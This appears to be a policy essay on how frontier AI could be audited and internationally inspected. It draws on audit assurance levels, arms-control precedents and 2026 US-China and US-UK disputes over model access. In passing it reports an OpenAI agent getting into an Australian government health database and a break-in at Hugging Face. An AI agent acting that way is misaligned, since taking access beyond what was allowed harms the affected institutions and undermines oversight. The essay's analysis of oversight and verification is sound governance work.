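Governments may lack the expertise or speed to do all of this examining themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that private firms and non-profits do much of it. The paper, published with the launch of AVERI, sets out the four assurance levels, the highest of which is "treaty-grade". Each level indicates how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusion, and in particular how much deception by the company the auditors could have missed.

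| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they may miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with some company documents | Undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some internals, safety files, incident records, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
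| 3: high | Several years | All models inside and out, any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, chip tests and short-notice site visits | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon. At level 1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 3, they could state that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, because they have accounted for its computing power.

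The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its best-known model. A developer may keep its public product under tight control while its own staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. An accurate audit of the product alone would then give a misleading picture of the company. The incidents of 2026 support this choice because they took place in the developers' own tests.

Accreditation is meant to make an audit's findings credible to people who don't know the auditor. An accreditation programme would certify auditors by grade and speciality. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" above this programme, modelled on the US audit board, which also inspects Chinese audit firms. The new body would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A foreign regulator could then rely on the accreditation instead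 of repeating the audit.

This might be enough between friendly governments but probably not between rivals, because according to the paper, a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high. Level 4 is intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but the paper describes it as infeasible today. It would also involve governments, several independently chosen teams, possibly staff from more than one country, and unannounced inspections, so the private route would share much of what makes a treaty agency hard to set up.

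Companies would also need a reason to submit to audits above level 1. The Decoder reports that Brundage expects much of the pressure to come from insurers and large corporate customers. In September, six companies pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Some US states have moved some way in this direction. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. Such laws let the public see whether an outsider examined a model, but a company can comply by reporting very little outside testing.

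Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign it agree to give independent evaluators adequate time, computing power and access, including to versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to undermine an evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs.

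### When governments audit and when private firms do

At the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues would let accredited private auditors examine a model's internals. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) would reserve most of that work for governments or auditors they appoint. They base this on nine auditing regimes, most of them American. Three cover products (civil aircraft, radio-frequency devices and medical software) and three cover cybersecurity (at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid). The others cover large online platforms, company accounts and financial securities.

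Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence, and ask who does each part. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Private parties also do most of the work in auditing company accounts.

Public bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are poorly understood and could seriously harm outsiders, where compliance is expensive to verify, and where the audit uncovers sensitive information. This is probably because a private auditor who hopes to be rehired has a motive to be lenient, and governments tolerate this less when a mistake could bring down an aircraft. But a public body can't examine every radio device on the market, and it can keep up more easily in an industry with few companies.

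Few companies develop frontier AI, and its risks are poorly understood. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies directly involved when tests for critical risks require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and test models from the outside. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this, more than the EU's AI Office now has for all its work.

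The comparison records who does the auditing but doesn't measure which arrangement catches more faults, so it can't show that the aviation system works better than the accounting one. It also considers each regime within a single jurisdiction, which limits its use for an international body. An American government tester is more independent of OpenAI than a firm that OpenAI hires, but Chinese officials would trust the government tester less. If governments followed Stein and colleagues' advice, the most sensitive tests would go to the auditors a rival state is least likely to believe.

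### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Critics of private auditing often object that no one should trust an auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays. AI already has a case that supports this objection. In September, Anthropic announced the first partnership to embed outside evaluators in a frontier company, with the consulting firm Accenture. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote its products to businesses, and according to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

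Refusing fees would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators depend on companies for access as well as money. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to examine its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

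The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, would bar an embedded evaluator from having other significant business with a frontier company. Accenture might well fail that test. Companies would embed several organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and let them publish after a time-limited process for removing secrets. Evaluators would need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. The letter prohibits company payments only if they depend on the result.

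Brundage and colleagues propose stricter independence rules for auditors at higher levels. At level 2, auditors would need income from several sources and a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. From level 3 on, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them. Stein and colleagues suggest a mix of public budgets and industry fees, with public bodies appointing auditors from a pool. If a levy on all developers funded the pool, the industry would still bear the cost, but no company could reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

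The best evidence that this can work comes from pollution control. Stein and colleagues cite a two-year field experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a sample of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited polluted less.

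Re-checking is harder in AI because a second team may get a different answer without either team being at fault, as the institutes' joint tests showed. Random assignment and central payment would work much the same way. But neither would give an auditor more than four days with a model, so any such scheme also needs a legal right to time and access.

### What governments and companies agreed in Paris

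The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 comes closest to a political endorsement of this approach. Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online. In a statement carried by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he named better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models as one of three priorities, along with sharing alerts about serious incidents and holding developers accountable.

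According to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration, as did the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first supporters, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

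The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They also plan a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models. This would help a network of institutes, because no member can accept a foreign result unless the results are comparable. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

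Libnanews (2026) reports that the declaration is not binding and that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The text leaves open who would do the independent testing and who would decide whether a company had broken its promise. A company that shortened an evaluation to four days could still claim to have allowed some independent testing.

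Another weakness is that the strongest testers, the United States and Britain, are not on the list. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did join the meeting remotely and offer the expertise of Britain's institute. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Burnham wants AI to be at the forefront of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

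## The case for two-party inspection, or for no global body

A treaty agency and a network of institutes would both be weak without the United States and China, and neither country signed the September call or the Paris declaration. The two countries could instead inspect each other before anyone builds a wider body. Together they have legal authority over most frontier developers. Each would trust its own inspectors and could answer a refused visit by refusing one in return. Other states could join once the two had worked out how to let an engineer into an AI company without exposing the company's secrets.

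Other critics want no global inspectorate at any stage. The Trump administration sees global governance of AI as a threat to American control over American technology. Some Europeans think their own law already does what an inspectorate would do, and sceptics of verification think software spreads too easily for anyone to police.

### Missile inspectors in Votkinsk and Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side first declared the number and location of these missiles. Inspectors from the other side visited the declared sites to check the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds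 of them Soviet.

Each side could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice but named the site only after it had landed. The host then had nine hours to get the team there.

Satellites and short visits could not show whether the Votkinsk missile factory in Russia was still building the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, because the factory also built a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe the solution in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors could check vehicles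 large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside a few missile canisters a year, but had no right to enter the factory.

The arrangement survived at least one serious dispute. In March 1990, while the two sides disagreed about how to operate a new American X-ray scanner, the Soviets sent three missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the inspectors scan them. The governments soon agreed on a procedure, and the monitoring continued.

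Inspectors can check for missiles at a factory gate, because a missile has to leave by road or rail. A model can leave a data centre by cable, so inspectors at an AI company would have to watch its network connections, which also carry customers' data and other secrets.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned, although the ban had no end date. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, no inspector had the right to investigate. The two governments traded accusations for five years, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

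### How inspections under New START ended

New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspection visits a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its front end with the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. Such managed access works because the inspectors need only a count. Most questions about a frontier model require somebody to run the model, which makes it harder to give inspectors an answer without also revealing secrets.

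The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty by March 2020, when they paused the visits because of the pandemic. The visits never resumed. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling to the United States, and in February 2023 it suspended its part in the treaty. Russia said it would respect the limits on warheads, but the United States could no longer send anyone to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

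Reciprocity is supposed to protect two-party inspection, because a state that closes its own bases to inspectors also loses access to the other side's. Russia accepted that loss, probably more easily because it could still count American silos and submarines by satellite. China and the United States would have fewer alternatives if they stopped inspecting each other's AI companies, since satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. Each might therefore be more reluctant to end the visits.

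But a two-party arrangement ends when either party leaves. A wider body would still have other members to inspect, a secretariat to preserve its methods, and governments with an interest in bringing the absent state back.

### Argentina, Brazil and the link to Vienna

Argentina and Brazil set up a two-party arrangement with outside support. Both had worked on uranium enrichment in plants closed to the IAEA, and neither had yet joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After military rule ended in both countries, their presidents toured each other's sensitive plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. They also founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro.

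Under ABACC, Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check plants in each other's countries. ABACC needs only a small permanent staff because it borrows most inspectors for each mission from the two countries' nuclear organisations. A commission with two members from each country governs it.

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in 1994. IAEA inspectors visit the same plants, often alongside ABACC's and with shared instruments, but each agency draws its own conclusions. Two states that inspect each other can also cover for each other, and outsiders could not rule that out while the only inspectors were Argentine and Brazilian. In 2011 the group of countries that export nuclear technology accepted the four-party agreement as an alternative to a stricter IAEA protocol that neither country had signed.

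Third countries would have the same worry about a pact between the United States and China. Each might overlook the other's dangerous tests in exchange for similar treatment, and a country like Barbados would never find out. A link to an international body would help, even if that body checked only a sample of their inspections.

The link did not end every dispute over secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect a design it regarded as its own technology. It then reached a compromise with the IAEA that let inspectors see enough of the surrounding equipment to account for the uranium.

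ABACC has two weaknesses as a model for the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil had largely ended their rivalry before they founded it, so their inspectors confirmed trust that politicians had already built. The two countries could also join their system to the IAEA, which was already 34 years old. An American-Chinese AI inspectorate would have no such agency to join, which weakens the argument that two-party inspection can come first.

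### What 99 inspection provisions show

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance with arms-control agreements by who does the inspecting. The mechanisms come from 31 agreements and date from 1959 to 2015. The team worked from a database maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing in April 2026.

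In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements among more states, they do so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspects under 26 per cent and an existing outside body under 21 per cent. Mutual inspection is therefore slightly more common than inspection by an institution, even in these wider agreements.

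Chennery and colleagues find that institutions carry out 9 of 13 challenge verifications, which take place when one state suspects another, although institutions account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Institutions also tend to have access to whole areas, whereas states that inspect each other concentrate on particular items, as the American teams did when they counted the warheads on one missile. An AI body would probably need both kinds of access, to look for undeclared tests across a company and then examine a single model closely.

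Chennery and colleagues recommend putting "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" first, while states prepare the ground for an international inspectorate. This order is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their figures. The database covers agreements between states, so it offers little guidance on how a government should oversee a company.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 33 treaties, and reach a different conclusion. They think two-party exchanges will be insufficient and want a new multilateral inspectorate for AI, because a treaty with many members would otherwise need hundreds of mutual inspections. The inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge automatically, so that no state would have to make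 the accusation. States have historically been reluctant to demand an inspection when a great power backs the suspect.

They explicitly set aside whether relations between the United States and China would allow such a treaty. Supporters of two-party inspection start from that problem, so the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about which question to answer first.

In the same analysis, all ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own means of monitoring, such as satellites, come from two-party treaties, and so do all seven bans on concealment. The United States and China could agree to a similar ban, promising not to hide large data centres from each other, well before they were ready to admit inspectors.

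Chennery and colleagues call the number of parties the "dominant predictor" of inspector type, but a cross-tabulation like this can't show that one causes the other. Washington and Moscow wrote many of the best-known two-party treaties, so the 95 per cent may partly reflect the habits of those two governments. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms represent far fewer independent decisions.

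The figures also describe only what negotiators wrote, not what inspectors later managed to do. New START's inspection provisions were the same in 2023 as in 2011, though by 2023 nobody was using them. The count doesn't measure whether states that inspect each other catch more cheating than an agency does, or whether their arrangements last longer.

Researchers who coded 128 agreements from the same database found a related trade-off. Two-party agreements had concentrated inspection and imposed heavy obligations, while wider agreements gave their members more room to consult each other but weaker powers to inspect. This result and the finding that institutions conduct most challenge verifications can both hold if a few wide treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, create strong inspectorates while many others provide for little more than declarations and meetings.

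For AI, the trade-off suggests that a body open to every state might attract members by asking little of them. Most governments would get a seat and a complaints procedure, but real knowledge of the models would stay with the countries that own the computing power.

### The American objection

On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks between governments about AI must not turn into global governance, as the Center on International Cooperation reports. He had taken the same line at the Council a year earlier. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, summarises that speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology,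 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

The objection is partly that an international body could impose costs on American companies without answering to American voters, and that most of its members might have no AI industry to lose. It is also about competition with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right, the country with the most advanced models has the most to lose from inspectors who slow its companies down or leak what they see.

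Supporters of an inspectorate can reply that checking a company is a much smaller power than governing it. An agency could report what its inspectors found and leave every decision to the company's home state. That would not fully satisfy Washington, because a public finding against an American company would pressure the government to act. But the American statements object mainly to foreign rules, not foreign inspectors, and such an agency would inspect without making rules.

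Other governments also have an interest in what American companies do. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran that agent. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI belongs before the Council because it makes knowledge useful for cyber, chemical and biological attacks easier to obtain. China, which is promoting its own international AI organisation, took the opposite position to Washington's.

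A global body could also be unfair to states without leading AI developers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections in states without nuclear weapons but largely exempted the arsenals of five powers. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb. An AI agency that inspected chip importers but was lenient with the leading developers would invite the same response. This is a reason to insist that its rules bind the developer states first, though that is the condition those states are least willing to accept.

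### Whether European law is enough

The title of Soares's article on the 2026 incidents, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, sums up the European case against a new body. The Commission can already order a company to open its models and can fine it for refusing. The law covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so it applies to American developers without a treaty or the consent of any state outside the EU. A new agency would take years to acquire powers that the AI Office already has.

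The argument is strong for models on the European market. It is weaker for a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, where a dangerous agent can still reach the outside world. Four EU lawmakers doubt that the AI Act covers models in development. A Chinese developer with no European customers could ignore EU regulators. The Act also excludes systems that states use only for military purposes.

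Even if the Commission had complete access, the rest of the world would still have to trust its conclusions. American officials might see a finding against OpenAI as trade policy, and Chinese officials might see a clean report on the company as a favour to an ally. The delay in testing Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders also suggests that a developer's home government can hold up European access. European law therefore offers powers and methods that an international body could copy, but it can't by itself reassure governments outside the EU.

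### Whether software spreads too easily

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says that anyone who calls for a comprehensive ban must explain how it would be verified, and that verification is almost impossible technically. States may keep their most advanced work secret. The technology has a vast number of users, often serves both civilian and military purposes, spreads quickly, and can become part of many other systems.

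Much of this is true of AI in general, but an inspectorate for frontier AI would examine only the few companies able to train the most capable models. Like Belfield's plan, this reply depends on scarce hardware, and access to it already crosses borders in ways that are hard to see. The US Commerce Department has had to restrict Chinese organisations' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, because a company can rent computing power without importing chips. Inspectors would need to know who rents a data centre as well as who owns it.

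Mixed civilian and military use is less of a barrier than Kozyulin suggests, since the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects ordinary industrial plants whose chemicals could also go into weapons. The judgement AI inspectors have to make is the harder problem. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, they must decide whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present.

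The ease of copying is also a reason to inspect early, since a check before the weights become public is the last one that can prevent harm. If software did spread too easily for a global body to control, two-party inspection would work no better, because a third country could train a dangerous model even if the United States and China kept every promise to each other.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

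The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents. Their first AI dialogue took place in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Including AI in the trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but the next tariff dispute may also disrupt the AI discussions.

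During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout instead of AI. The Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to share.

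The US and China still lack much of what an AI incident channel would need, according to specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the job. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have met Chan's threshold.

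In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most useful step towards inspection, since neither country could accept the other's findings without understanding its methods. But they would be sharing descriptions of tests, and neither has offered the other access to a model.

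When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent told CNBC. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector would find compliance very hard to check in any case, because an officer whose approval is formally required can still approve every recommendation within seconds.

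The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

The Cold War suggests that inspection can come long after an incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk 24 years later.

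## Which states must sponsor the body

When the September call appeared without American or Chinese support, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned whether global rules for frontier AI could ever be effective. The countries that signed are mostly middle powers with money, engineers and markets, but the leading AI companies are under the jurisdiction of other governments.

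Supporters of founding the body without the great powers think it can win them over later. It could hire staff, develop methods on whatever models it can get, and be ready when an accident makes Washington or Beijing want an inspectorate. Sceptics expect inspectors without access to produce little, and doubt that either great power would later join an organisation whose rules it didn't write.

The two camps partly mean different things by "sponsor", because a sponsor can do at least four jobs. It can fund the body, host its headquarters, and defend it politically when a company or government accuses it of bias or calls it a security risk. It can also order companies to admit inspectors and punish those that refuse. One state doesn't have to do all four jobs, and the founders of two Cold War inspection bodies divided them very differently.

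### The founding of the nuclear agency

On 8 December 1953, seven years after the United States first proposed an international atomic authority, President Eisenhower presented a more modest plan to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would distribute it for electricity, farming and medicine. The United States had the largest stockpile, so it could give away the most without falling behind. American officials also expected nuclear technology to spread whatever they did, and preferred it to spread under rules they had helped write.

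The Soviet government replied that a ban on using nuclear weapons had to come first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that power reactors produce material for bombs, so an agency that promoted reactors would help spread weapons. He was right about the reactors, and his objection is much of the reason the agency needed inspectors.

When talks with the Soviet Union stalled in 1954, the United States went ahead without it and negotiated a draft statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, South Africa and Portugal. Together, the eight states ran the West's main nuclear programmes and supplied its uranium. In the summer of 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to discuss the draft. Its leaders probably saw that the agency would exist with or without them, and that staying out would leave it under Western control. Early in 1956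 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the eight in Washington to revise the text. That October, 81 states approved it unanimously at a conference in New York.

India argued hardest about the inspectors. Homi Bhabha, who led its atomic programme, said inspections would fall on poorer countries that needed help, while countries with their own uranium and bombs would escape them. The final statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only in projects that the agency supplies or that states choose to put under its safeguards. Because suppliers preferred to sell fuel directly, the agency had very little to inspect for some years.

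The United States and the Soviet Union therefore did not have to open their weapons plants to the inspectorate they founded, so they gave up little by sponsoring it. This is the main reason for caution about the precedent, because an AI inspectorate would have to start by inspecting companies in its most powerful sponsor states.

Under Article XXI of the IAEA's statute, the statute would take effect once 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of five named countries: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This ensured that the agency would have serious nuclear states behind it when it opened, but no single state could block it by refusing to ratify. The four Western countries could meet the three-country requirement without the Soviet Union, which would have needed at least two of them to join it. The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, the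 day the United States ratified. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty has a stricter rule, under which all 44 named states must ratify, and it is still not in force.

The agency also managed without the People's Republic of China for its first 27 years. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but joined only in 1984. It entered an organisation that others had designed, which sceptics of a middle-power start say great powers won't do. But China was joining its peers, since the United States and the Soviet Union were already members.

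Austria, neutral since 1955, provided the IAEA's seat in Vienna, so the great powers did not supply everything. The United States supplied the first director general, Sterling Cole, a former member of Congress.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international bodies, suggests that formal treaties found support more easily at the end of the Second World War than they do now, when many formal and informal organisations share the same policy field. Microsoft has an interest in the question because it would be among the companies inspected. This may be correct, but the nuclear agency's founders approved its statute during the Cold War, in the same month that the Soviet army was fighting in Budapest. Bad relations between great powers don't rule out a treaty if each power gains from it and has to expose little.

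### The observer force in Sinai

Egypt and Israel founded a much smaller body in 1981, and they were both its sponsors and the parties under inspection. Their peace treaty of 26 March 1979 returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in stages and limited the troops and weapons each side could keep in four zones along the border. The two governments were to ask the UN for soldiers and observers to check those limits.

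MFO's *ORIGINS March 26, 1979*, the force's own account, says everyone involved understood that the Security Council might not approve a UN force. The Soviet Union, which could veto any force, opposed the treaty, and most Arab governments rejected it. On the day of the signing, President Carter therefore sent identical letters to President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Begin of Israel, promising that if the UN did not provide a force, the United States would see that another was set up and maintained.

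The mandate of the UN's existing force in Sinai ran out that July, and the UN did not formally consider a new one. An American field mission already in the desert took over some of the checks. On 18 May 1981 the Security Council's president announced that its members could not agree. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pact for Sinai peace force completed by 3 nations* (1981) reported in June that American, Israeli and Egyptian negotiators had finished a draft in two days of talks. Egypt and Israel signed the protocol in Washington on 3 August, eleven weeks after the Council's announcement, creating the Multinational Force and Observers.

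The MFO's published protocol leaves most of the authority with the two countries that the force inspects. They appoint the director general for four years and can replace him or her early. They also approve the military commander and the budget, and agree on which nations may send troops. But the protocol protects the force's daily work. Its members take orders only from the director general and the chain of command. Observers check the zones at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either side. The commander must send the findings to both sides at the same time, within 24 hours of a check. A country that has broken the limits then has 48 hours to correct the violation.

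The United States signed only as a witness, but its help was essential. American law allowed it to pay up to 60 per cent of the cost of setting up the force and a third of the annual budget afterwards (U.S. Code's *22 USC 3423*). Egypt and Israel pay the other two thirds. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *MFO accord signed in a ceremony*, the United States set aside $125 million for the first year, and each of the three governments was to pay $35 million a year from 1983. Egypt and Israel chose a retired American diplomat, Leamon Hunt, as the first director general. He appointed a Norwegian general as commander and ran the preparations from a temporary headquarters in Virginia (MFO's *Preparation*).

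Other countries committed themselves late. When Egypt and Israel signed, only Fiji had announced it would send troops. Britain's agreement with the director general, printed in the UK government's *Exchanges of Notes* (1982), took effect on 21 April 1982. The force began work four days later, on the day Israel completed its withdrawal. Fourteen states now supply its soldiers. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and several others also gave it money in 2025, according to the MFO.

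A coalition founded the force outside the UN despite Soviet opposition, and it is still working after 44 years, which gives some support to people who want to go around a blocked Security Council. But the force could do its job without Soviet help, because the Soviet Union had no troops in Sinai and owned none of the land. In an AI inspectorate, the United States and China would be in the position of Egypt and Israel, because they control what the inspectors need to see. Canada, Norway and the other middle powers could send good people, like Fiji, but only after the United States and China had agreed to be inspected.

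AI also has no obvious counterpart to the United States in 1979, which was strong enough to reassure both sides and willing to pay to do so. No third country has that kind of influence over both Washington and Beijing.

### The 2026 dispute over British access

Britain's experience suggests that skill and money are not enough to secure access for a middle power. Its AI Security Institute employs about 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and other governments have begun to treat the institute as a blueprint, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

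In the summer of 2026, the United States tightened its control over who may use American models. An executive order in early June provided for the US government to see certain models before any other partner, under a voluntary arrangement. On 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the company cut off all its customers to avoid compliance problems. Later that month, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. By August the companies also needed government approval for their lists of trusted partners, according to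 two people who spoke to CNBC, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

The effect reached Britain on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for approved partners, which did not include the British institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. The Financial Times broke the story, and the institute acknowledged the central fact in a published letter, so it doesn't depend on leaks. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

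On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the policy applied "because they're American companies" and covered every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report.

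The policy may have been less uniform than the official suggested. The British government said its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the public release. Either American testers had already finished with the model, or the US government was making exceptions.

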